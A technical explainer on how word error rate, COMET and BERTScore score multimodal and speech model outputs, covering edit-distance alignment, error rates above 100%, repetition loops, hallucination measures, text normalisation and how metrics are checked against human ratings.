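# Word error rate, COMET and BERTScore in multimodal evaluation: how they score, how they fail, and when people must check

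## How speech and text outputs are scored against a reference

A multimodal model takes in speech, video, text or a combination of these, and typically responds in text. Given a recorded lecture, it may have to transcribe it, translate it, answer a question about it or summarise it. Evaluators usually grade the output against a reference, which is a transcript, translation or answer that in most cases was written by a person. Software makes the comparison because a test set can contain thousands of outputs and human graders are slow and expensive. Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure for transcripts, COMET for translations and BERTScore for answers and summaries.

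Each task has its own metric mainly because the tasks differ in how many right answers they allow. A good transcript reproduces the exact words the speaker said, so counting the words that differ is a sensible start. Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference; lower is better. This method works poorly for translation, because good translations of the same sentence can use different words. "The meeting starts at nine" and "We begin at nine o'clock" could both be good translations of the same German sentence, but they share only two words.

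Early translation metrics compared strings, with BLEU matching short runs of words and chrF matching short runs of characters. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, describe how trained metrics such as COMET replaced them, followed by large language models (LLMs) instructed to act as judges, with a closer fit to human judgement at each step. COMET is a neural network trained on past human ratings to predict the score a person would give, using the source, the output and the reference. Some developers have moved on from trained metrics. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, on the grounds that xCOMET (a relative of COMET) and the similar MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation.

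Answers and summaries can be worded in even more ways. BERTScore handles this without human ratings. A pre-trained language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. BERTScore then pairs tokens in the output with the closest tokens in the reference and averages the similarities.

WER counts edits, COMET predicts a rating, and BERTScore measures the closeness of embeddings. None of them directly measures whether an output is true or useful. For example, if the reference is "the new method did not improve accuracy", a transcript that drops "new" and one that drops "not" each have one error in seven words, a WER of 14%, but only the second reverses the finding.

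### MCIF, a benchmark that uses all three

*MCIF* (Multimodal Crosslingual Instruction Following; Papi, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) applies the three metrics to a single set of recordings. Its core is 21 talks from ACL 2023, a computational linguistics conference, with two hours of English video and about 15,500 words. A model receives a talk as text, speech, video, or speech and video together, plus a written instruction in English, German, Italian or Chinese. It must infer the task from the instruction and reply in the instruction's language. The 13 tasks consist of four versions each of question answering and summarisation, one per form of input, three of translation and two of recognition (transcription). Models can take a talk whole or in automatically cut pieces of about 16 seconds, except in summarisation, which uses only whole talks. The team added 79 talks for summarisation, to reach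 100 talks and roughly ten hours.

The references matter as much as the metrics because every score is relative to them. For the transcripts, two professional linguists corrected the output of a speech recogniser and were instructed to leave out disfluencies. A model that writes down every false start and repeated word therefore gets a higher WER. For question answering, annotators with a background in machine learning and language processing wrote at least ten questions per talk: three general ones that are the same for every talk, three after reading only the paper's abstract, and four after watching the talk. They also recorded whether the answer is in the audio, the video, both or neither. The reference summary is the paper's abstract. This is cheap and reasonable, but the abstract summarises the paper, and a speaker with only a few minutes may well have left out some of what it covers.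 Professional translators then translated all of this into the other three languages.

Papi and colleagues compute WER after running the text through the Whisper speech recogniser's normaliser, which standardises features such as case and punctuation. For translation they use the standard COMET model, wmt22-comet-da. For answers and summaries they rescale BERTScore so that zero corresponds to random output in the target language.

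The scores from these metrics are hard to compare. On the short pieces with a fixed instruction, Phi4-Multimodal had a WER of 6.8, a COMET score of 80.2 and a BERTScore of 37.1 for question answering. The best question-answering BERTScore among all 23 models was only 46.1, from Gemini 2.5 Flash on whole talks. The same results include WERs above 100 and BERTScores below zero, so the scores are not percentages of a perfect mark.

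MCIF is also the validation data for the 2026 Instruction Following track, a competition at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). The short track asks for transcription, translation, spoken question answering and a surprise task, using audio clips of 15 to 20 seconds. The long track uses recordings of about six minutes and adds summarisation and dividing a talk into titled chapters. According to *NAVER LABS System Re-implementation for the IWSLT 2026 Instruction-Following Task* (2026), outputs on MCIF are again scored with WER, COMET and BERTScore. BERTScore fits one rule of the track poorly. When a talk doesn't contain the answer to a question, only the sentence "Not answerable." or its set translation counts as correct, but BERTScore measures how similar a response is to that sentence.

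Developers who want one number per system sometimes add the three scores together. *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) reports a total of 2.0708 for its main system, the sum of 0.8877 for recognition (one minus WER), 0.7550 for COMET and 0.4281 for BERTScore. But there is no set way to weigh a wrong word against a predicted rating or a distance between embeddings. In *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track*, Zanon Boito, Yadav and colleagues (2026) report results for two versions of a model that tied for first place. One version had a WER of 12.0%, a COMET score of 0.772 and a BERTScore of 0.428. The other was better at transcription (10.5%) and translation (0.781) but had a BERTScore of only 0.400. Under FBK's formula the first version wins, 2.080 to 2.076, solely because of its higher BERTScore. For their own question-answering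 tests, Zanon Boito and colleagues had three LLMs give a yes-or-no verdict on each answer instead of using BERTScore.

### Segments and systems

A segment is one scored unit, such as a sentence, an utterance or an audio clip. A segment-level score rates a single output, while a system-level score rates a system over a test set. COMET's system-level score is normally the average of its segment scores.

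Segment boundaries are not obvious in speech. Software cuts the MCIF audio at pauses or other convenient points, which may not match the sentence boundaries in the reference translation. Papi and colleagues therefore join all the translated pieces of a talk and recut the text with mwerSegmenter, a tool that aligns it with the reference sentences. IWSLT's Offline ST track, a speech translation competition, does the same before it ranks systems by COMET. If the tool cuts in the wrong place, words move into the neighbouring sentence, and both segments can lose points even though the translation was fine.

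In *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) compared 22 speech translation systems on 16 benchmarks and found that most speech benchmarks lack reference translations. So they used quality estimation, which scores a translation by comparing it with the source, without a reference.

### What human raters do

Human ratings are used to train COMET and to judge any translation metric. Most of these ratings come from three methods. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful example, in which the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!"

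In direct assessment (DA), a rater reads the translation and gives it one number from 0 to 100, perhaps 25 here. The "da" in wmt22-comet-da refers to this method.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert marks each faulty stretch of text and classifies it by type and severity. A minor error usually deducts one point and a major error five. A rater might mark "Spanish" and "I" as major mistranslations and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error, for a score of −11.

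In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters still mark errors and their severity, but not their type. The rater marks the same three spans, then sets a slider between 0 and 100%. The guidance at WMT25, the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, described 0% as "broken", 33% as "flawed", 66% as "good" and 100% as "perfect", so this translation would score below "flawed".

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards of the WMT campaigns. The methods are still changing. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show raters several translations of the same document together. Even with this help, two professional translators scoring the same text differed by 17 to 19 points on average. A metric cannot be expected to match human scores more closely than raters match each other.

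Summaries require other criteria. Kocmi and colleagues used separate seven-point scales for faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence, whereas BERTScore gives a single score for all four.

### How evaluators judge a metric

Researchers test a metric by collecting human ratings for a set of outputs, running the metric on the same outputs and checking how well the two agree. Suppose people give four translation systems average scores of 82 (A), 78 (B), 71 (C) and 60 (D), and a metric gives them 0.84, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.74. The metric agrees with people on which system is better in five of the six possible pairs, but it ranks B above A.

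| Pair | Human difference | Metric difference | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | +4 | −0.02 | No |
| A − C | +11 | +0.04 | Yes |
| A − D | +22 | +0.10 | Yes |
| B − C | +7 | +0.06 | Yes |
| B − D | +18 | +0.12 | Yes |
| C − D | +11 | +0.06 | Yes |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human raters. If the metric agrees with the raters on five of six pairs, its pairwise accuracy is 83%. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. In this example, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* compares metrics on single segments using a variant of tau that allows for ties.

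Pearson's correlation also accounts for the size of the differences. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Here it is a high 0.95, even though the metric ranked the wrong system first. Much of that figure comes from D, the one clearly weak system, and without D the correlation falls to 0.76. Lavie and colleagues cite this sensitivity to outliers as a drawback of linear correlation and use measures based on ranking.

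Plain pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie between two systems the same as a large difference. The main system-level measure at WMT25 was therefore soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the p-values from the human ratings and the metric. These p-values indicate how strongly the scores support one system over the other. Each pair's score is one minus the absolute difference between the two p-values. If the human ratings give 0.20 for A against B and the metric gives 0.65, the pair scores 0.55, whereas plain accuracy would give it 0. The two measures gave nearly the same averages, but the soft version separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for the plain version.

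The WMT25 results below are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The segment column is the share of correct comparisons between translations of the same source text, ties included, so it is on a different scale from the other column.

| Metric | Pairwise accuracy, systems | Accuracy, segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.839 | 0.352 |
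| chrF | 0.783 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.772 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | 0.701 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-src | 0.476 | 0.193 |

Sentinel-src is a control that receives only the source text, not the translation. Its score of 0.476, about what random guessing would achieve, is a baseline for judging COMET's 0.701. chrF, which only compares characters, beat COMET in both columns, which complicates the idea that trained metrics have superseded string matching. The result surprised Lavie and colleagues, who point to deliberately difficult source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages than in earlier years, and say that it needs more analysis.

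The LLM judges did better than the other metrics at ranking whole systems but fell behind on single segments. Averaging over a test set cancels much of the random error, so a judge with erratic individual scores can still rank systems well. Claude 4's scores would have been a decent guide for a team choosing between two translation systems, but a poor one for choosing which sentences to send to a human translator. No metric in these averages scored above 0.558 on single segments.

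## Word error rate, and why it can exceed 100%

Written as a formula, word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the substitutions, deletions and insertions and N is the length of the reference in words. The error counts depend on how the two texts line up, so the definition uses the alignment with the fewest edits, whose total is called the Levenshtein distance. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters in place of words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, counts characters for Mandarin, which has no spaces between words.

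Suppose a speaker says "the train leaves at nine" and a model writes "train leaves at at night". The scoring software fills in a table with the reference words down the side and the output words along the top. Each cell holds the smallest number of edits needed to turn the reference up to that row into the output up to that column.

| | (nothing) | train | leaves | at | at | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
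| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| train | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| leaves | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| at | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| nine | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The top row counts only insertions, and the left column counts only deletions. Every other cell holds the smallest total that any of three moves gives. A step down from the cell above adds one for a deleted word. A step right from the cell on the left adds one for an inserted word. A diagonal step adds nothing if the two words match and one for a substitution if they differ.

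The cell where "train" meets "train" is 1, because the words match and the diagonal neighbour holds 1 (for deleting "the"). In the bottom-right corner, "nine" meets "night". The steps from the diagonal and from the left each give 2 + 1, and the step from above gives 3 + 1, so the minimum is 3. Tracing the path back gives one deletion ("the"), one insertion (the second "at") and one substitution ("night" for "nine"). Three errors in five words is a WER of 60%.

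The minimum total has only one possible value, but von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* that different combinations of substitutions, deletions and insertions can reach it. If "at nine" is transcribed as "nine today", that is either two substitutions or a deletion and an insertion. Some tools settle such ties by giving insertions and deletions a weight of 4 and substitutions a weight of 3 during alignment, so a published count of insertions depends slightly on the software.

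### Scores above 100%, and no score at all

Two corners of the same table show the extreme cases. The bottom-left cell gives the edits needed when the output is empty, which are five deletions for five reference words. The rate is therefore 100%, as it is for an empty output with a reference of any other length. The top-right cell gives the edits needed when the model writes five words but the reference is empty, as it would be for a clip of silence. N is then zero and the rate is undefined, so evaluators need a convention. *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) sets the insertion ratio to 1 in such cases, however many words the model wrote.

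Each substitution or deletion accounts for one word of the reference, so S + D can't exceed N. WER can still exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no limit. *AP-GRPO* (2026), which deals with speech disorders, gives a real example in which the speaker's prompt was "bat" and the model wrote "bat bay a at". Three insertions against a one-word reference give a WER of 300%, and "1 minus WER", which people often report as accuracy, is −2. FBK's total score, described above, starts from 1 minus WER, so a transcription this bad would cancel out a good translation score.

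The number of errors cannot exceed the length of the longer text. A WER of 400% therefore requires an output at least four times as long as the reference, so output length is the first thing to check when a score is above 100%.

A transcript that scores above 100% can still be more useful than an empty one, which scores 100%. *Universal-WER* (Ouzerrout, 2024) gives the example of the Finnish word "tervetuloa" ("welcome") transcribed as "tervet tuloa". Most Finnish readers would presumably understand it, but the stray space and extra letter count as a substitution and an insertion on a single reference word, so the error rate is 200%.

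### Pooled and averaged rates

If a test set has 50 clips with 20 words each, it has 1,000 reference words, and a model that makes 50 errors has a WER of 5%. If the model also gets stuck on one otherwise correct clip and repeats a phrase for 400 extra words, the total rises to 450 errors and the WER to 45%, although the other 49 transcripts have not changed.

This calculation pools the counts: it adds up the errors in all clips and divides by all the reference words. Some evaluators instead work out a rate for each clip and average the rates. The two methods agree when all clips are the same length, but otherwise they can be far apart:

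| Clip | Reference words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a lecture | 190 | 19 | 10% |
| A question | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| "Thank you" | 2 | 6 | 300% |
| **Pooled** | 200 | 25 | **12.5%** |
| **Average of the three rates** | | | **103.3%** |

If all 25 errors were in the lecture, the pooled rate would still be 12.5%, but the average would fall to 4.4%. Unlike pooling, which weights every word equally, averaging gives a short clip as much weight as a long one. Short clips can therefore dominate an average, since a one-word clip scores either 0% or at least 100%, as *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text* (2023) notes.

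Both methods are valid. Averaging seems reasonable for a voice assistant, where each command succeeds or fails separately, while pooling seems reasonable for lecture captions. Around 2000, NIST, the US standards agency, reported both a WER for the whole collection and a mean WER per story for its tests on news broadcasts. *S-DiverSe* (2026), a Spanish speech dataset, pools all utterances, so larger groups of speakers count for more. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, averages over 50 languages so that each language counts equally.

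A single test set can distort an average across several just as easily. Koudounas and colleagues report an average WER of 99.9% for the speech model SALMONN over ten collections of recordings. Its WER on one of them, the TED talks in TED-LIUM, is 591%, and without that collection the average would be about 45%.

A single extreme score barely moves a median. *PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tested speech language models on 500 Persian clips. Gemma-3n-E4B had a mean WER of 889% and a median of 50%, while Qwen2.5-7B had a mean of 232% and a median of 100%. Gemma's WER was therefore almost four times Qwen's by the mean but half of Qwen's by the median. Gemma's high mean came mostly from repetition loops, which made up 13.4% of its outputs but contributed 86% of its mean. Collapsing the repeated phrases lowered Gemma's mean to 58% and Qwen's to 101%.

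### What pushes a transcript past 100%

Speech language models write one token at a time, and each choice depends partly on the text so far. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, the likeliest next words are often the same phrase again, and the model may repeat it until it reaches a length limit. *WaxalNet* (2026) covers 19 African languages, and native speakers who reviewed the outputs found endless loops from Whisper models in 14 of those languages. In one example, a model transcribed the start of a clip in Soga correctly and then wrote "emiti" over 100 times. Loops affected only 1.2% of outputs from Whisper-Tiny and 0.6% from Whisper-Small, but the corpus example above shows that a few loops can be enough to inflate the word error rate. CTC recognisers almost never looped, because they write at most one token per short frame of audio, so the length of the recording limits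 the length of the output.

Evaluators set the maximum length of a model's output. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) reports that Whisper-small, before any adaptation to impaired speech, had a character error rate (CER) of 103.57% when it could produce up to 200 tokens per clip. The clips averaged 2.4 seconds. With a block on repetition, a wider search and a limit that depended on clip length, the CER fell by 26 points. Adapted versions of the model improved by only 2 to 5 points because their output rarely looped. Much of the apparent benefit of adaptation was therefore an artefact of the metric. A low fixed limit would have replaced insertions with deletions, because some clips ran to more than 18 seconds and the ends of their transcripts would have been cut off.

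Sometimes a high WER accurately reflects poor transcription. *WAXAL* (2026) describes a version of Whisper fine-tuned on Malagasy that had a WER of 110%. Loops and stuttering made up 86.6% of its outputs, and only 14 of 2,290 had a WER below 30%.

Large commercial models loop too. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), an experiment on oral-history recordings, a researcher inspected 12 transcripts with very high WERs. Eight, all from Gemini, each repeated one passage between 46 and 3,924 times. The other four were fluent, on topic and at most 1.5 times as long as the reference, but hardly matched its wording. Nobody compared these four with the audio, so it's unclear whether the models invented the text.

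Invented text is easiest to recognise when nobody is speaking. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking Whisper's stock phrases, such as "Thank you for watching", to YouTube material in its training data. WER is poor at detecting these phrases, because four invented words over a silent clip add only 0.4 points to a pooled WER on 1,000 reference words. When someone is speaking, a short invention can score the same as an empty output. In one of the paper's examples, "ripped ocean jumper" became "Thank you.", which scores 100%. A longer invention scores higher. When "it can't be done" became "I'm going to start with the first one", the score was 180%.

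Models that follow instructions can also raise their WER by adding text to the transcript. "Sure, here is the transcription of the audio:" adds eight words, which raises WER by 200 percentage points on a four-word command but only 5 on a 160-word passage. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring a data object containing only the transcript. They excluded refusals from the scores, which helps GPT-4o because it refused 10% of the clips. GPT-4o-mini refused every clip, so it has no WER.

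Some models answer a question instead of transcribing it. If the speaker asks "what is the capital of France" and the model writes "the capital of France is Paris", four words match, two are missing and two are extra. The WER is 67%, which is better than the 100% for an empty output, even though the model did the wrong task.

When a model translates speech instead of transcribing it, the errors are usually substitutions, so the score tends to rise towards 100% but not far beyond it. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on Malaysian recordings in which speakers mix Malay and English. Its character error rate (CER) was 8.9% when it detected the language itself and 14.9% when the language was set to Malay. Of 91 clips that were mostly English, the Malay setting led it to write 57 in Malay, and those 57 accounted for 46% of its errors. Some of these translations may have been good.

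### Cutting the score off at 100%

The simplest defence against loops is to count no more errors in a clip than it has reference words. Other rules limit runs of insertions or clean up the output first. In the corpus example, where the loop was in an otherwise correct 20-word clip, the choice of rule matters more than the 50 ordinary errors:

| Scoring rule | WER for the test set |
|---|---|
| Count every inserted word | 45% |
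| Cap each clip's errors at its reference length | 7% |
| Count a run of insertions as at most four | 5.4% |
| Collapse repeated phrases before scoring | 5% |

Zolkepli caps the error rate of each clip because, with only 25 clips per language, a few loops could move a language's score by tens of points from one round of training to the next. With the cap, Whisper large-v3-turbo had a CER of 54.6% and Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia, had 55.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the cap, Whisper had 89.7% and Parakeet 56.4%. Whisper looped on 154 of 1,250 clips and Parakeet on none.

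The cap makes the comparison steadier, but it hides the most important practical difference between these two models, which is that one of them gets stuck on 12% of clips. Someone choosing software for live captions would want to know that. Zolkepli publishes both scores and the number of loops, which seems the best solution.

Sedukhin and Kostin (2026) chose the limit of four insertions in a row in *asr_eval*, arguing that one word repeated 100 times harms a reader's understanding less than 100 errors in different places. They concede that the rule is too lenient when a model transcribes noise as a long passage without repeats, and plan to try counting the distinct words in an insertion instead. Another drawback of collapsing repeats is that the score then describes the model plus a clean-up program, which is fair only if users get the program too.

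A related measure, the match error rate, divides the number of errors by the total number of matches and errors, so it can't exceed 100%. "Bat bay a at" scores 75%. Von Neumann and colleagues object that such a bound limits how many errors the measure can register. For example, a correct 20-word transcript with 400 extra words scores 95%, and one with 800 extra words scores 98%.

### Hallucination and WER

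Hallucination is fluent output with no basis in the input. Even at ordinary error rates, WER can change little when the amount of hallucination changes a lot. *Grounded in Sound* (2026) describes training meant to reduce how often a recogniser adds words the audio doesn't support. On meetings recorded with headset microphones, insertions fell 28%, from 1,598 to 1,145, but pooled WER fell only from 16.70% to 16.28%. Most of the remaining errors were substitutions and deletions.

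Most earlier figures on how often this happens come from Whisper. Koudounas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found wholly invented phrases in about 1% of transcripts. Of these, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example by promoting violence or implying false authority.

Atwany and colleagues measured hallucination across 20 models. They took 1,000 clips from each test set and had GPT-4o mini compare each output with its reference and label the output as a hallucination, another kind of error, or correct. The hallucination error rate (HER) is the share of outputs labeled as hallucinations.

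| Model and recordings | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Whisper large-v3, medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3, US Supreme Court | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Whisper-Tiny, home environments | 122.1% | 41.9% |
| SpeechLLM-1.5B, meetings | 127.3% | 54.4% |
| HuBERT-large, noise designed to mislead | 109.8% | 100.0% |

Whisper large-v3 had nearly the same WER on medical conversations and Supreme Court recordings, but over three times as many hallucinations on the court recordings. A WER above 100% also doesn't show how much a model invented, since the HERs in the last three rows range from 42% to 100%.

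Atwany and colleagues measured distribution shift, meaning how much recordings differ from familiar material, as the distance between the models' internal representations of audiobooks and those of other recordings. Their main result was that this distance had a correlation of 0.91 with the rise in HER, slightly stronger than with the rise in WER. Air traffic control was an outlier because writing "23" where the reference had "two three" counted as an error.

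The HER figures depend on the accuracy of GPT-4o mini's labels. The model was given the reference and the output but not the audio, so if the reference left out some speech, a correct transcription of it could look invented. In a check on 500 outputs, the agreement score was 0.60 between the model and a human annotator, compared with 0.71 between two people. All 500 outputs had a WER above 60%, so the claim that low WERs can hide dangerous hallucinations is plausible but has little human confirmation.

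SHALLOW, the benchmark by Koudounas and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no label with four scores. The lexical score weights the ratios of inserted, substituted and deleted words by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The phonetic score compares how the two texts sound, the morphological score covers grammar and sentence structure, and the semantic score uses language models to estimate the change in meaning. The team ran 12 models on ten collections of English speech and measured how closely each score tracked WER, first for results with a WER below 10% and then with the limit raised in steps to 90%.

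| Correlation with WER | Below 10% | Below 30% | Below 50% | Below 70% | Below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Phonetic | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Morphological | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Semantic | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.22 |

WER approximates all four scores well when errors are few, but it stops reflecting grammar and meaning as errors increase. The high lexical figure is not very surprising, since the lexical score uses the same edits as WER.

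The paper describes the negative correlations in one place as based on pairs of models and collections, and in another as based on samples. Individual samples seem more likely, because the averages for whole collections don't show a negative correlation. HuBERT's semantic score, for example, rises from 4 to 48 to 79 as its WER rises from 4% to 59% to 96%. WER may therefore still separate easy recordings from hard ones but fail to rank badly garbled sentences.

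WER doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. In medical recordings, Phi-4 transcribed "i can not rotate my neck" as "i can rotate my neck", which reverses the meaning but has a WER of only about 17%. It also transcribed "i cant breathe" as "i can not breathe", which keeps the meaning but has a WER of 67%. SHALLOW's semantic score, where higher is worse, was 61 for the first error and 11 for the second. But SHALLOW doesn't use the audio either, and it counts misheard words and bad grammar as well as invented content, so it is better described as a breakdown of transcription errors than as a hallucination detector.

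### Recordings with several speakers

The standard formula compares two strings of words, but a meeting has one string per speaker, and a system's labels, such as "Speaker 2", don't identify the participants. Von Neumann and colleagues compare several ways to extend the definition. The best known, cpWER (concatenated minimum-permutation WER), joins up everything each speaker said, tries every way of pairing the real speakers with the system's speakers, and uses the pairing with the fewest errors.

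Suppose Ana and Ben say ten words each. The system gets all 20 right but puts Ana's "good morning" under Ben's name. Ana's transcript now has two deletions and Ben's has two insertions, so cpWER is 20%. ORC-WER instead assigns each reference utterance to whichever system transcript gives the fewest errors, so the result is 0%. ORC-WER suits live captions, where viewers can usually see who is talking, but meeting minutes need cpWER. MIMO-WER is even more lenient because it also lets the system change the order of utterances by different speakers.

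Long recordings also allow accidental matches, because a word missing from the first minute may turn up in the fortieth. The time-constrained version, tcpWER, matches words only if they occur close together in time. Von Neumann and colleagues measure how much of a cpWER comes from confusing the speakers by recalculating it with the speaker labels that give the fewest errors and subtracting the result from the original. For Ana and Ben, the difference is the full 20 points.

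## Where word error rate and human readers disagree

Every version of WER compares words as strings of letters, so "gray" is an error if the reference has "grey". Text normalisation removes differences of case, punctuation, spelling and number format before the software compares the words. Suppose the reference is "we'll pay twenty dollars for the grey coat" and a model writes "we will pay $20 for the gray coat". Few readers would find anything wrong with this transcript, but its WER can be anything from 63% to zero:

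| Treatment of both texts | Errors | Reference words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare as written | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| Expand contractions | 3 | 9 | 33% |
| Also use American spelling | 2 | 9 | 22% |
| Also write amounts as figures | 0 | 8 | 0% |

The length of the reference changes too, because "we'll" becomes two words and "twenty dollars" becomes one.

Capitals and punctuation also have a large effect on WER in real recordings. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) gives an average WER of 21.83% for raw text and 11.29% for the same text in lower case without punctuation, so about half of the apparent errors came from capitals and punctuation. The Whisper normaliser, with some additions for German, lowered the average further, to 10.16%.

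Normalisation can also change which model has the lower WER. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) reports WERs on cockpit speech of 68.49% for Whisper large and 70.20% for the turbo version, both on raw text. After basic normalisation, turbo had the lower WER, at 49.49% compared with 52.23% for large.

### The Whisper normaliser

The most common normaliser is the one OpenAI released with Whisper. For English, it removes fillers such as "um", expands contractions, converts British spellings to American ones and standardises numbers. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) that the normaliser might be too closely fitted to Whisper's transcription style, since they developed the two together. They compared it with an independent normaliser and found similar effects on most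 test sets, but on three, their own lowered Whisper's WER significantly more.

The larger problem is outside English, where the normaliser has no language-specific rules. It replaces punctuation with spaces, along with every character that Unicode classes as a "mark". In Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Thai, many vowels are marks attached to a consonant. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) shows that the normaliser splits the Hindi word "udaharan" ("example") into "ud" and "haran". This doesn't affect Finnish, because Unicode can store a letter such as "ä" as a single character.

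Removing the vowels hides many real errors. The Hindi words का and की are the masculine and feminine forms of "of", and both become क, so confusing them no longer counts as an error. Splitting words also makes the reference longer, which lowers the error rate further. Manohar and colleagues found that the normaliser cut the WER of Whisper-small by 5.1 points in English and 3.2 in Finnish, but by 21.9 in Hindi, 41.5 in Tamil and 152.2 in Malayalam. Some of each drop is legitimate, since punctuation matters little in any of the five languages, but the pattern suggests most of the improvement in Tamil and Malayalam is an artefact. Meta and AssemblyAI adopted the same routine for some of their models, so their older error rates in these languages may also be too low.

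The normaliser in *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a dataset of two language varieties from Cameroon, fixes this by replacing everything except letters, digits, apostrophes and combining marks with a space. It keeps apostrophes because French words such as "j'ai" need them.

### mu-bench: checking WER against native speakers

*MU-BENCH* (Li and Ray, 2026) measures how closely WER matches human judgement under different kinds of normalisation. The recordings are phone calls in which native speakers of English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin play customers of an AI banking agent. Six commercial recognisers transcribed the full set of 4,270 utterances.

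The comparison with people used 300 utterances, 60 per language. One native speaker per language compared the recognisers' transcripts with the reference, without knowing which company had produced them, and marked each as having no error, a minor error or a significant error. An error was significant if it seriously distorted the meaning or misspelled any part of a detail the caller was supplying, such as a name, email address or confirmation code. In total, the speakers rated 1,847 transcripts.

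Li and Ray then gave the same categories to an LLM, GPT-6 Astra. Their utterance error rate (UER) is the share of utterances in which the LLM finds a significant error, averaged over the five languages.

They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters here because only 263 of the 1,847 transcripts had a significant error. A judge that passed every transcript would agree with the raters 86% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

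| Text compared | WER, any difference | WER, best cut-off | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Whisper normaliser | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| LLM normaliser | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

WER is a percentage and the raters chose categories, so comparing them requires a cut-off. The first column counts any remaining difference as a significant error. On raw text this catches every significant error, but only 19% of the transcripts it flags have one. The second column uses the cut-off that best fits these same ratings, which makes WER look slightly better than it should. When Li and Ray chose the cut-off using four languages and tested it on the fifth, the 0.67 fell to 0.65.

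The paper's abstract compares 0.78 for the LLM judge with 0.53 for WER. The 0.67 seems a fairer figure for WER, because few people would fail a transcript over "hey" instead of "hi". Using it reduces the judge's lead from 0.25 to about 0.11. The lead is much larger on raw or Whisper-normalised text, which is what most evaluators have.

The LLM normaliser rewrites each output in the format of the reference. It needs the reference because "52", for example, could be spoken as "five two" or "fifty-two". It reconciled 5,363 transcripts that still differed from the reference after the Whisper normaliser, mostly because of digits, phone numbers and email addresses. But it can also correct real mistakes, and it rewrote 12 of the 263 significant errors to match the reference. A version that normalised each text separately was worse, with a kappa of 0.65 for the judge.

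The Whisper normaliser made the LLM judge less accurate, probably because it removed useful information. It turned "ashley.brown@email.com" into "ashley brown email com", while the reference kept the spoken "dot" and "at". A judge given the raw text can match the two addresses.

The judge gained almost nothing from the LLM normaliser (0.78 against 0.76, within the margin of error), so an evaluator who uses the judge can skip the normaliser. This also saves money, because GPT-6 Astra cost $7.39 per 1,000 transcripts as a normaliser and $1.62 as a judge. A much smaller model normalised nearly as well for 22 cents, but it was a noticeably worse judge (kappa 0.68), mainly because it missed errors. The wording of the instructions also matters. With LASER, a published set that penalises missing filler words, GPT-6 Astra's kappa was only 0.56 on LLM-normalised text.

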